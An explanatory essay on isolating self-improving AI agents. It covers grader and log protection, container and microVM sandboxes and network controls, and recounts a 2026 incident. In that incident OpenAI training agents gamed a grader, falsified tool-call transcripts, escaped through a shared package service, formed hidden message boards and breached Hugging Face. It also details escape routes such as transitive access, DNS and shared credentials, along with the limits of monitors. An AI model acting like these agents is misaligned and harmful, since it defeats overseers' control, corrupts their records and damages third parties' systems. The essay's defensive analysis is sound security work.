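What an agent learns on one kind of task may also change its behavior on others. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 2025 result from Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit their graders on programming tasks later misbehaved on unrelated ones. Retesting only the skill that changed could therefore miss misbehavior elsewhere.

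Developers have to start testing a model before it is finished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. The company now plans to run alignment evaluations throughout a model's life, including on models it never intends to release.

### What the agent must not be able to change

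A self-improving agent needs permission to change something. To work out what it must never change, we can start with what makes a test result meaningful. A grader g reads a log ℓ of what the agent did and produces a score:

s = g(ℓ)

If the agent can alter the grader, it can give itself any score. If it can alter the logs, even a perfect grader will score a false record. Node 114 changed what the grader received without changing the grader itself. Both the grader and the logs must therefore be outside the agent's control.

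Agents have attempted both kinds of interference. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, or to insert code into the grader's container. None of the attempts it observed to manipulate their tool-use records affected the logs that graders and monitors read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found that agents had worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheats, including log tampering.

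Scores are also comparable only if each version has the same resources. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements was to attempt a task several times and pick the best answer. This is a legitimate technique, but it costs more, and an agent that could raise its own spending limit could improve its score just by buying more attempts. Those attempts would cost real money even if everything in the sandbox was simulated. The spending limit therefore also has to be set from outside, where the agent can't change it.

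The last two items follow from the definition of a sandbox. The company showed that everything the agent could reach was expendable (R ⊆ D) only for a particular set of credentials and network rules. R may grow if the agent can issue itself a new key, which adds to the resources it starts with, or edit the network rules, which adds routes between resources. The earlier check then no longer applies. OpenAI's changes after the incident include controls to stop a workload from altering its own network boundary.

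If W is the part of its reach that the agent can change, the requirement is

W ∩ {grader, logs, spending limit, credentials, network rules} = ∅

An agent with no permission to edit a log file may still be able to edit the program that writes it. In an ordinary agent, the harness often keeps the log. If the agent can rewrite its harness, another program, such as the proxy that makes calls on the agent's behalf, has to keep the log instead.

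The firewall assistant needs particular care because its job is to edit network rules and read logs. It may change the test firewall's rules, but not those of the firewall around the sandbox. It may read or even corrupt the invented security logs, but it must not be able to alter the record of its own actions.

### Snapshot, change, retest, release

The company can let the assistant improve itself if it separates the version that changes from the version that does real work.

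Retesting begins with a snapshot of everything that affects the assistant's behaviour, including its instructions, notes, tools and harness code. Engineers can later confirm that they are running the same version by comparing hashes, short codes that change if any file changes. If the company rents the model, it can record only the model's exact version name, so it should also repeat a fixed set of requests now and then to check for unannounced changes by the supplier.

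The assistant then works on a copy inside the sandbox. It can save notes, write scripts and rewrite parts of its harness any number of times, since nothing real depends on the copy. Software outside its control records each change. The company needs to run a full test only when it has a version it might release, not after every note. An engineer first reads the differences between that version and the snapshot, and checks again what the assistant can reach, because a new tool may have given it access to something new.

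In 2026 research on alignment failures, Anthropic used some benchmarks to improve against, held others out, and used a third group to measure capability. This is a useful model for the retest. The firewall assistant could practise on one set of simulated attacks and face a second set whose results it never receives. A third set of tests would check that it can still do its routine work. If its score rises on the practice attacks but not on the held-out ones, it has probably learned to handle those particular attacks rather than attacks in general. The held-out set also becomes less reliable with use and needs new attacks from time to time, because each time the company rejects a version and tries another, it selects for success on that set too.

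The version that passes becomes a frozen release. In production, it can read its notes but cannot add to them, and it cannot edit its tools or code. It can send proposed notes to a queue for the company to consider in the next cycle, but if cycles are weekly, the assistant may repeat the same mistake for a week. An engineer can correct an urgent problem sooner, but the correction is also a change and needs at least a short retest.

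A reset has to cover more than the assistant's own machine. OpenAI found that agents in training had left notes in shared services, often as a form of memory, and that other agents later came across them. The company testing the assistant should clear any shared store the assistant could write to, or give each version a new one.

If a release misbehaves, the company should go back to a snapshot from before the fault appeared rather than let the assistant keep improving in the hope that the fault will disappear. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested self-modifying programming agents on benchmarks that an attacker had contaminated. Some of the later versions wrote insecure code even on ordinary tasks, and the contamination often persisted after further rounds on clean benchmarks. The original Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the contamination until the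 researchers changed a prompt that had asked for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks. An old snapshot is safe to return to only if it predates the contamination, so the company should keep older snapshots as well as the latest one, and record which tests shaped each version.

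## Isolating the computer: containers and virtual machines

Suppose the firewall assistant needs to find which addresses have the most failed logins. It writes a short script to count the failures from each address, and the harness runs it. The script can't read the log file directly from the disk. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, the memory and the network connections. The script makes a request, known as a system call, to open the file. The kernel checks whether the script is allowed to do so and, if so, reads the data and returns it.

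Anyone who takes over a kernel controls every program running on it. How well a sandbox protects the host, the real machine underneath, therefore depends mainly on which kernel receives the agent's system calls and what an attacker would have to break to get from that kernel to the host.

### One command, five arrangements

With no isolation, the script runs as an ordinary process on the host. The host's kernel checks only whether the user account that started the script may open the file. The script can read and delete whatever that account can, so the agent can do damage even when nothing has failed. If the harness uses the same account, the script can also read and delete the harness's credentials. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains why METR does not let agents run commands this way on Hawk, its platform for testing them.

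A container gives the script its own files, process list and network connections, but the script's system calls still go to the host's kernel. The host can be exposed by a flaw in that kernel, a careless setting, or a flaw in the runtime, the program that sets up the container. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in runc, a common runtime, that left a reference to a host folder open. Until runc's developers fixed it, a specially made container could use that reference to reach the host's files. The paper also reports that capable models found and exploited the weaknesses that researchers had planted in SandboxEscapeBench, a container test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

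gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. gVisor's documentation calls it an "application kernel", since it runs as an ordinary program. The script's request to open the log goes to this program, which does much of the work itself and makes a narrower set of calls to the host. An attack written for the host's kernel hits gVisor's code instead. To reach the host, the agent would normally have to take over gVisor's kernel and then get past the Linux restrictions around it, the two layers described in gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*. METR warns that testers can misread gVisor, because some dangerous controls appear to be open inside it. These are imitations, and writing to them never reaches the host.

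In a microVM, such as those that Firecracker and Kata Containers create, the script's system call goes to a real Linux kernel that serves only that microVM. This guest kernel reads the log from a simulated disk. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, provides the disk and uses features of the processor to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. An agent that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of that kernel but not of the host. To escape the microVM, it also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor.

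A separate kernel also protects the software that enforces the sandbox's rules. Red Hat (2026), which sells a Kata-based product, points out that NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox runs its proxy and supervisor on the same kernel as the agent. A successful attack on that kernel could corrupt the enforcement software as well as bypass it.

A full virtual machine handles the command the same way, but it simulates a more complete computer, so it can run Windows or an old operating system. The host is still exposed only if the hypervisor or the processor fails. A full virtual machine isn't automatically safer than a microVM, because each additional simulated device adds code that could contain a flaw.

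These boundaries address attacks on the kernel but leave other routes open. An agent doesn't need to escape if it can contact a vulnerable service on the host over the network, as gVisor's *Security Model* notes. The same document describes a processor flaw that can leak data between virtual machines sharing a processor core.

### What stronger isolation costs

Start-up time is a weak reason to prefer containers. Pillar Security reports start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for Daytona, a container product, and about 150 for E2B, which uses Firecracker. Over the firewall assistant's 1,000 early runs, that adds up to about 90 seconds for Daytona and 150 for E2B. Copying a machine's files can take much longer than starting it. METR says the first Kata sandbox on a new machine can take a few minutes if its image (the saved set of files it starts from) is large.

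Memory is a larger problem. Containers on the same host can share spare memory, but a microVM on METR's platform that uses Amazon's Nitro hypervisor gets a fixed amount and can't exceed it even briefly. The default is 2 GiB, so 100 assistants running in parallel would reserve about 200 GiB. With Kata, the limit also has to cover the host's cache for the virtual disk. If a busy disk pushes the total over the limit, the host kills the virtual machine mid-task.

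METR also measured how quickly a simple loop could start one program after another in Kata. The loop started about 35 programs per second in the most restricted mode, on half a processor, and about 410 in the open mode. Both modes used the same virtual machine. The difference came from a security feature that records each program before letting it start. This gap disappeared when 64 loops ran at once. The delay would noticeably slow an agent that compiles software one file at a time, but probably not the firewall assistant.

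Some programs don't work at all under stronger isolation. The limits in this table apply to METR's platform, and other installations may differ.

| Arrangement | What must fail before the agent controls the host | Limits on METR's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Nothing, if the account is an administrator's; otherwise the host's kernel | METR refuses to run it |
| Container | The host's kernel, the runtime or the settings | Few, and it can use graphics chips |
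| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the Linux restrictions around it | No graphics chips |
| MicroVM (Nitro) | The hypervisor or the processor | No graphics chips; normally no 32-bit programs; browsers' built-in sandboxes fail |
| MicroVM (Kata) | The hypervisor or the processor | No graphics chips or 32-bit programs; only x86-64 processors |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor, with more simulated devices, or the processor | METR does not offer it |

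The lack of graphics chips matters for agents that train other models. METR lets testers make an exception, but the part of the sandbox that uses the chip then runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel. To compensate, METR suggests blocking internet access, monitoring the agent more closely, requiring human approval or using a dedicated machine.

gVisor also slows programs that make many system calls. Its compatibility has improved, and in April 2026 gVisor's developers wrote that agent harnesses now fit well within what it can run.

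A microVM seems the best choice for the firewall assistant. The assistant writes its own scripts, so nobody can check in advance which system calls it will make, and it doesn't need a graphics chip or old software.

### Snapshots and one machine per task

A hypervisor can save a virtual machine's disk, memory and processor state as a snapshot, then restore all three later. Resetting a container's files is just as easy, but saving its running programs is harder because the host's kernel holds part of their state.

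Inspect, AISI's software for testing models, creates a separate sandbox for every test item so that the items can't interfere with each other. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a short-lived sandbox for each session, because a sandbox shared by several users can carry contamination between them. Keeping a pool of machines already running reduces the wait for a new sandbox.

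Newer systems can also save and restore a machine in the middle of a task. According to Rashidi, DeltaBox does both in under ten milliseconds by saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint. At that speed, saving a checkpoint before each of 300 commands would add less than three seconds. The harness could let the agent try a risky command, examine the result and undo the command. Another system in Rashidi's survey treats each action as a transaction that it can reverse. Its developers report that it intercepted every high-risk command in their tests and never failed to roll one back, but the tests covered only the dangerous commands that someone thought to include.

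Rolling back one machine can leave it inconsistent with the others. Suppose the assistant blocks an address on the test firewall, and engineers then restore only the assistant's machine. The rule remains on the firewall, but the assistant's local record of adding it is gone. The engineers also need to restore the firewall to the same moment and cut the conversation stored by the harness back to that point, or the model will continue from work that no longer exists.

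Convenience features can also weaken a reset. SideKernel, the microVM sandbox for Apple computers, starts a new machine each time, but a "save" command inside the machine carries installed programs and settings over to later sandboxes, including any changes an agent has made to those programs.

### Ways around a working boundary

Programming agents need a project's files, so many sandboxes share a folder with the host. SideKernel automatically shares the folder the user starts it from. The agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that folder, which *SideKernel* lists as an accepted risk. The separate kernel does not protect these files. The virtual machine is therefore a sandbox only if the user can accept the folder's contents being lost or disclosed, for example because the folder is a copy of a project with nothing confidential in it. Sharing the original folder as read-only stops the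 agent from damaging the files but not from disclosing them.

A credential file causes a similar problem. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an agent with too many permissions "still holds every key it was handed" when it runs in a container or a microVM. If the assistant's machine held the live firewall's key and could reach that firewall, the assistant could change it without breaking out of the machine. According to guidance from the University of Cambridge, Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product, keeps the login token for Claude outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's vault does with credentials.

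The easiest fault to miss is letting the agent write a file inside the sandbox that a trusted program later runs outside it. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Inspect, gives the example of a shared folder that contains the settings file used to start the sandbox. An agent that can edit this file could give the next sandbox more privileges, so Inspect blocks Docker sandboxes from writing to host files unless the tester explicitly permits it.

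Build scripts and editor settings carry the same risk, and the damage may come a week after the agent's machine was deleted. Sometimes a user can trigger it just by opening the folder. Rashidi cites a flaw in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111, which could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the warning about it. Through such files, the agent can therefore change anything that the outside program can change.

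Engineers should therefore treat everything that comes out of the sandbox as untrusted. They should keep start-up settings out of shared folders and run the agent's code only in another sandbox until someone has reviewed it. This applies even to the firewall assistant's login-counting script, which an engineer might find useful and want to run on her own laptop.

Giving an agent access to the host's container service is another serious fault, because that service can start new containers with greater privileges. AISI warns that Inspect's checks on shared folders don't catch this. An agent that has to build containers can instead use a separate container service inside its own virtual machine, which Docker Sandboxes provides.

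Even a machine with no shared folders or keys can reveal real information. In an experiment by AISI, the OpenClaw assistant explored a sandbox with no outside connections except proxies to language models. It worked out the operator's full name, the organisation's name and part of its cloud infrastructure. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and security certificates. A careful tester would replace these domain names with invented ones before the first run.

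### Separating tools, host and network

In August 2025, AISI published a protocol for choosing a sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host machine or compromising it. Network isolation controls the model's contact with other systems, including the internet.

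An agent may need strong isolation on one axis and little on another, so it helps to separate them. If the firewall assistant could only search invented logs with a fixed tool, it would run no code of its own, and host isolation would matter much less. Once it can write and run scripts, it needs strong host isolation, even if its network connections lead only to the test firewall.

AISI provides three plugins for building these environments. One runs containers with Docker and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes, software that manages many containers across several machines, for larger and more complex tests. The third uses Proxmox to run virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI's technical leads and the senior staff responsible for a test decide case by case what each test needs. AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, keeps the same principle of matching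 containment to risk.

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so the agent's scripts have no direct access to the harness or its logs. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) applies this design to the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Each of their commands runs in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and network addresses the user allows. SideKernel instead puts the whole agent in the microVM, so a flaw in the harness would not directly expose the host.

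A harness outside the sandbox still has to read what the sandbox sends back, and AISI expects that agents may one day try to attack Inspect this way. AISI also warns in Inspect's documentation that creating a sandbox doesn't move every tool into it. For example, a web search tool still works after the tester disables the container's network. METR gives a similar warning about search tools that run on a model supplier's servers, and advises testers to treat them as network access.

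AISI also advises against relying on an account without administrator rights inside the container, because a capable model may obtain those rights. In August 2025, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, although it was already running more tests of deliberate escape.

### Comparing products

Rashidi surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation systems on a shared test. In *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), one of the more detailed comparisons, Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products with their default settings on a single Linux machine. They ran the same data-analysis program in each and counted how many kinds of system call the isolation software made to the host's kernel. Fewer kinds generally mean fewer places to attack. They also checked how many of 14 kernel features with a history of security flaws an agent could reach.

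| Product | Type | Kinds of system call | Risky features within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 of 14 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 7 of 14 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 of 14 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 of 14 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 of 14 |

Arrakis did best on one measure and worst on the other, partly because it let programs inside the sandbox use the interface for running virtual machines. Being able to reach a feature doesn't mean an attack on it would succeed, and an attacker who takes over a microVM's own kernel is still inside the microVM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov sensibly give no overall ranking.

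They consider the version of the isolation software in each product to be the most important variable for its users. The underlying projects usually release a fix on the day they disclose a flaw, but products can take much longer to adopt it. In May 2026, the default Firecracker version for self-hosted E2B had not changed for 399 days. A company that chooses a microVM for its stronger boundary should therefore check the software's version before relying on it.

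In September 2026 TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a more practical test. TNG built a fake application containing keys and user data, put other fake secrets outside the project folder, and told agents using Claude models to escape. It tried six types of attack on four sandboxes, and none blocked all six. TNG developed two of the four sandboxes and doesn't give the number of runs, so the results are better evidence of particular weaknesses than of which product is best.

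In TNG's tests, Claude Code's built-in sandbox blocked writes outside the project, but the agent still sent the application's keys to an outside server. Anthropic had said this sandbox limits commands to approved network addresses, so the result may depend on the settings TNG used. Nono, which relies on controls in the host's kernel, couldn't hide an individual file inside a permitted folder on Linux. In TNG's own container, the agent deleted the entire file system but didn't harm the host, so the sandbox worked as intended unless the container held the only copy of something valuable.

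*SideKernel* includes an October 2026 comparison of five microVM products. Its 23 tests cover convenience features, such as sharing files and keeping installed programs, and don't measure how hard the products are to escape. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. SideKernel's developer chose the tests and ran them himself, though he fixed the criteria in advance to reduce bias.

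### Who uses a sandbox

The same developer surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used programming agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox. The other 42 (about 62%) were not; seven had stopped using one and 35 had never used one.

The true share could be quite different. The developer recruited people through Georgia Tech, his professional network and a startup community in Zurich, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He thinks sandbox use is probably much lower among programmers in general. But seven of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox also said their agent's built-in one was sufficient, and counting them as users would raise the share to 49%. Even a random sample of 68 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

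The 33 current and former users complained most often about network connections and having to set everything up from scratch, with eight mentions each. Seven complained about sharing files. These problems give developers a reason to open more routes between the sandbox and the host, including the shared folders that can make a sandbox unsafe.

Of the 35 people who had never tried a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and only four had looked into it and found it too hard. A sandbox that is on by default would probably reach more of them than one that is easier to install.

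## Isolating the network, and whether isolation can hold a capable agent

Suppose the firewall assistant runs in a microVM and cannot break out of it. It still has outbound access, which is the ability to send traffic from the sandbox to other systems. Its scripts have to contact the test firewall and the store of invented logs, and they sometimes need a software library that the machine doesn't have. An agent can do serious harm with outbound access without attacking the host.

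### Direct and transitive access

An agent has direct access to a system if the network lets the agent's own machine send traffic there. It has transitive access if it can get a permitted system to pass the traffic on. Suppose the sandbox blocks every connection to the internet but allows one to a package server, which supplies software libraries. If that server downloads missing libraries from the internet, there is a route

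assistant → package server → internet

and no rule about the assistant's own machine will close it. To keep the internet out of the agent's reach, R, the company has to make sure that no chain of arrows leads there, however long the chain is.

A flaw in the package server can also open a path that the map doesn't show. The safest way to draw the map is therefore to assume that the agent has taken over every service it is allowed to contact, and to work out what it could do with each one. Lampson's transitivity rule has much the same effect.

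The industry group CoSAI distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In its example, restrictions on an agent that handled gym reservations covered which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. Network controls limit only what an agent can reach, so a permitted service needs its own limits on what the agent may do.

### Four network arrangements

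| Arrangement | What the agent can contact | Main cost | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing outside its machine, except through the harness | Someone must install everything beforehand | Tools that run outside the sandbox, such as web search |
| Default-deny list | Approved destinations only | Someone must maintain the list | Whether a destination can store, fetch or forward data |
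| Cached package mirror | Copies of software libraries | New versions arrive late | Whether agents can write to the mirror, and whether it has internet access |
| Open internet | Any public system | Outsiders bear the risk of the agent's mistakes | Everything |

Having no network is the easiest arrangement to verify. It suits an agent that analyses a fixed set of files, but not the firewall assistant, which needs a firewall to manage. If a task needs a file from the web, the lack of a network also makes the task impossible, and testers might not notice.

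A default-deny list blocks all connections except approved ones. Willison (2026) describes several sandboxes with such a list, including his own. The weak point is that an approved destination may allow more than the approver realized. Anthropic once approved an address for its own service without noticing that the service accepted file uploads, so data could be sent out through it.

A cached package mirror holds copies of software libraries, so agents can install software without contacting the public internet. Some mirrors download missing packages on request, which means they need internet access while an agent is using them. The alternative is to separate fetching from installing. *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how Homebrew, a program for installing software, is making this change. Its fetch phase has network access and can write to the cache, while its install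 phase runs offline with a read-only cache. A company could do the same with two machines. One would download approved packages each night, and the other would serve them to agents and have no internet connection. An agent that needed a new library might have to wait a day for it. The library could also be malicious, and Homebrew's release notes warn that its sandbox cannot make untrusted software safe to run.

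Some developers try to give agents read-only access to the web. But any request sends some information, even if only in the address, and some websites will store it. Alderson criticises OpenAI for assuming that agents could not write to the internet if a proxy blocked the type of request that normally submits data.

Open internet access is the most realistic arrangement, and some abilities can only be measured with it, but it is also the most dangerous. The UK's AISI deliberately allowed it in a series of cybersecurity tests in 2026, with the developers' safety filters off. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs. These actions included contacting real people with malicious files. An agent with open internet access is not in a sandbox, however strong its virtual machine is, because it can reach other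 people's systems, which are not expendable.

The firewall assistant needs a network that blocks all connections by default and allows only those to the test firewall, the invented logs and a read-only package mirror filled in advance. OpenAI also chose a mirror, but it downloaded packages on request.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In spring 2026 OpenAI gave each agent in training or testing its own container and controlled the container's network separately. OpenAI says some agents had no internet access and others had limited browsing through a web cache. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many agents logged in with the same credential.

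On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not open. After a long search for another way to get the files, it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a protein database, wrote a note there asking other agents to upload the database. More agents found the notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They didn't need to hack anything, because the shared credential already let them write files.

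By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them send requests to the internet through it. They relied partly on information from the message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but the tests continued.

Agents also left notes outside the message board. Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki for this purpose. On 26 May they began making some edits under a name that looked like an administrator's.

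On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

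Agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that agents had administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they knew about and rebuilt Artifactory without the shared credential. The rebuild also erased the message board, but those leading the response did not yet know the board mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

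The repair held for about two days. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, and that afternoon they started a new message board. According to Greenblatt, who investigated the incident with two colleagues from METR, an agent could use the main board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Over 50 agents joined it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

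An event on 9 July shows the difference between direct and transitive access. An agent had gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its container, and it tried to contact the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next day agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one part of one server to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They ran code on 41 production workers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

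Both investigations found that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve. They could already produce the secret code that counted as a correct answer, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Greenblatt concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

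Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an alarm about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials led to an investigation. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and announced its involvement the next day.

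The breach of Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists changes that include an alert system that calls a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

### The faults in the design

The main fault was that every agent could contact Artifactory, which had internet access. OpenAI had blocked the agents' machines from reaching the internet directly, but an agent could get around this once it could make Artifactory send requests.

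The second fault was that agents could write to a store that other agents could read. This made every other flaw much more useful. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the agents are properly separated, on average only one of them will be able to use the flaw, but if they share a message board, all 10,000 can use it once one posts it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so even very unlikely discoveries were worth planning for.

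The shared credential was a separate mistake. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that Artifactory identified agents in separate containers as a single user. Once one agent found a way to use the credential to gain administrator rights, any agent with the same credential could do so too.

The clean-up was also incomplete. The earlier agents had left a signing key and code for forging administrator credentials in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found both and used them to become administrators, as the earlier agents had, without having to discover anything new. On the same day, other agents escaped from one of Artifactory's own containers through a kernel flaw that was already public.

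People saw warnings in late May and on 27 June, but nobody stopped the tests. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response.

### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required microVMs for all work in the affected research environment, and at first denied that work any outbound access. It then removed Artifactory from the environment altogether. The longer-term repairs address different faults:

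| Repair | Fault it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted code runs in virtual machines | Agents escaped from their containers | Routes through permitted services |
| Separate network controls around the sandbox and around the cluster | One compromised layer could open the way out | An exception that both controls share |
| OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces supporting services | Artifactory was a way out and a message store | Flaws in the services that remain |
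| Monitors outside the agent's control | OpenAI's main monitors did not cover these tests | Behaviour the monitors do not recognise |
| Staff must pause a run if they cannot dismiss a severe alert | Staff saw warnings and let the tests continue | Alerts that never arrive |
| OpenAI's own models regularly attack its sandboxes | Earlier testing had missed the flaws in Artifactory | Flaws that those models also miss |

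Virtual machines fix a real weakness, but probably not the one that mattered most. The agent that took over its host machine on 9 July still could not reach the internet directly, and an agent that had stayed in its container could have used Artifactory just as well. A virtual machine around the agent also doesn't protect services outside it. Artifactory's own containers needed stronger isolation too, because an agent that controlled the service could attack them from the inside.

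Two network controls help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing during a month of tests. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Now add a 2% chance that both controls make an exception for the same unsafe service. The chance of an open route becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.2%

This is about nine times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared exception. The numbers are invented, but Artifactory was a real exception of this kind. A second firewall that also allowed traffic to Artifactory and from Artifactory to the internet would not have helped.

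The repairs to supporting services therefore seem the most important. High-risk agents may now use only a cached internet service, and technical controls are meant to block every other route to the internet, whether direct or through another system. For other research work, OpenAI can approve fetching live pages through the same service case by case. Many agents still share the service, so OpenAI has to make sure they cannot leave messages in it.

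The repairs have slowed OpenAI's research. In August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

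They have not closed every route, either. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September an agent in an OpenAI training sandbox got onto the internet, and that stopping it took two and a half hours. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case, in which the agent used DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, to communicate with an outside chatbot. DNS is easy to overlook because almost every program uses it, and it is another transitive route because a lookup can pass through several servers before one answers. OpenAI again paused training of the model involved.

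### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal programming agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI now requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the breach, using monitors it had improved with what it learned from the incident. An unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. The agents also seem to have assumed that a grader would read their commands but not their reasoning, and a model that assumed otherwise might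 write less openly.

Records of an agent's commands can also be wrong. Greenblatt found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the investigation contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed one command and the machine ran another. OpenAI observed no tampering that affected the logs its graders read, so the two accounts may concern different attempts or different logs. The falsifications Greenblatt found were small tests, and the transcripts still showed the agents preparing them, but some of the investigators' evidence was false.

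False transcripts are another reason to keep the record of an agent's actions outside its control. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, recommends a record that allows additions but no changes. A network gateway outside the sandbox can provide part of such a record, because it records the traffic an agent actually sends, whatever the transcript shows. Alibaba's firewall gave the first warning about ROME in this way. But a gateway wouldn't show why an agent was contacting a package service, so the company needs both kinds of monitoring.

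An alarm also has to lead to a decision. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses what happened on 27 June, when uncertainty counted in favour of continuing.

The events of 19 July suggest how much the rule might help. The alarm came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The rule would have required staff to pause them by about 12:33. Over the next five hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service for managing secrets and took control of a host machine. The rule would have helped less against the fastest steps. On 11 July, an agent posted the stolen credentials to the board only 26 minutes after the first leak from a Hugging Face server.

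False alarms are the main threat to a rule like this. Suppose one run in 1,000 includes an escape attempt, and a monitor catches 90% of such attempts but also flags 1% of harmless runs. In 1,000 runs, it would produce an average of about 0.9 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. Alderson warns that people tend to stop believing a security tool when most of its alarms are false. The staff would need enough time to investigate each alarm, and managers who didn't complain when a pause turned out to be unnecessary.

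OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody answers an alert. This would help when the person on call is asleep.

### Is sandboxing sufficient?

Several security specialists regard the incident as an ordinary failure to keep systems apart. Horatau, a security engineer, argues that OpenAI put agents trained to find vulnerabilities in an environment that was never designed for hostile code. He notes that browser developers expect an attacker to get through the sandbox eventually, and they plan to limit the damage. Dominic White of the security company Orange Cyberdefense, interviewed in *'Really embarrassing'* (van Rooyen, 2026), also blames basic flaws rather than AI brilliance. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, believes that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped and broken into most networks.

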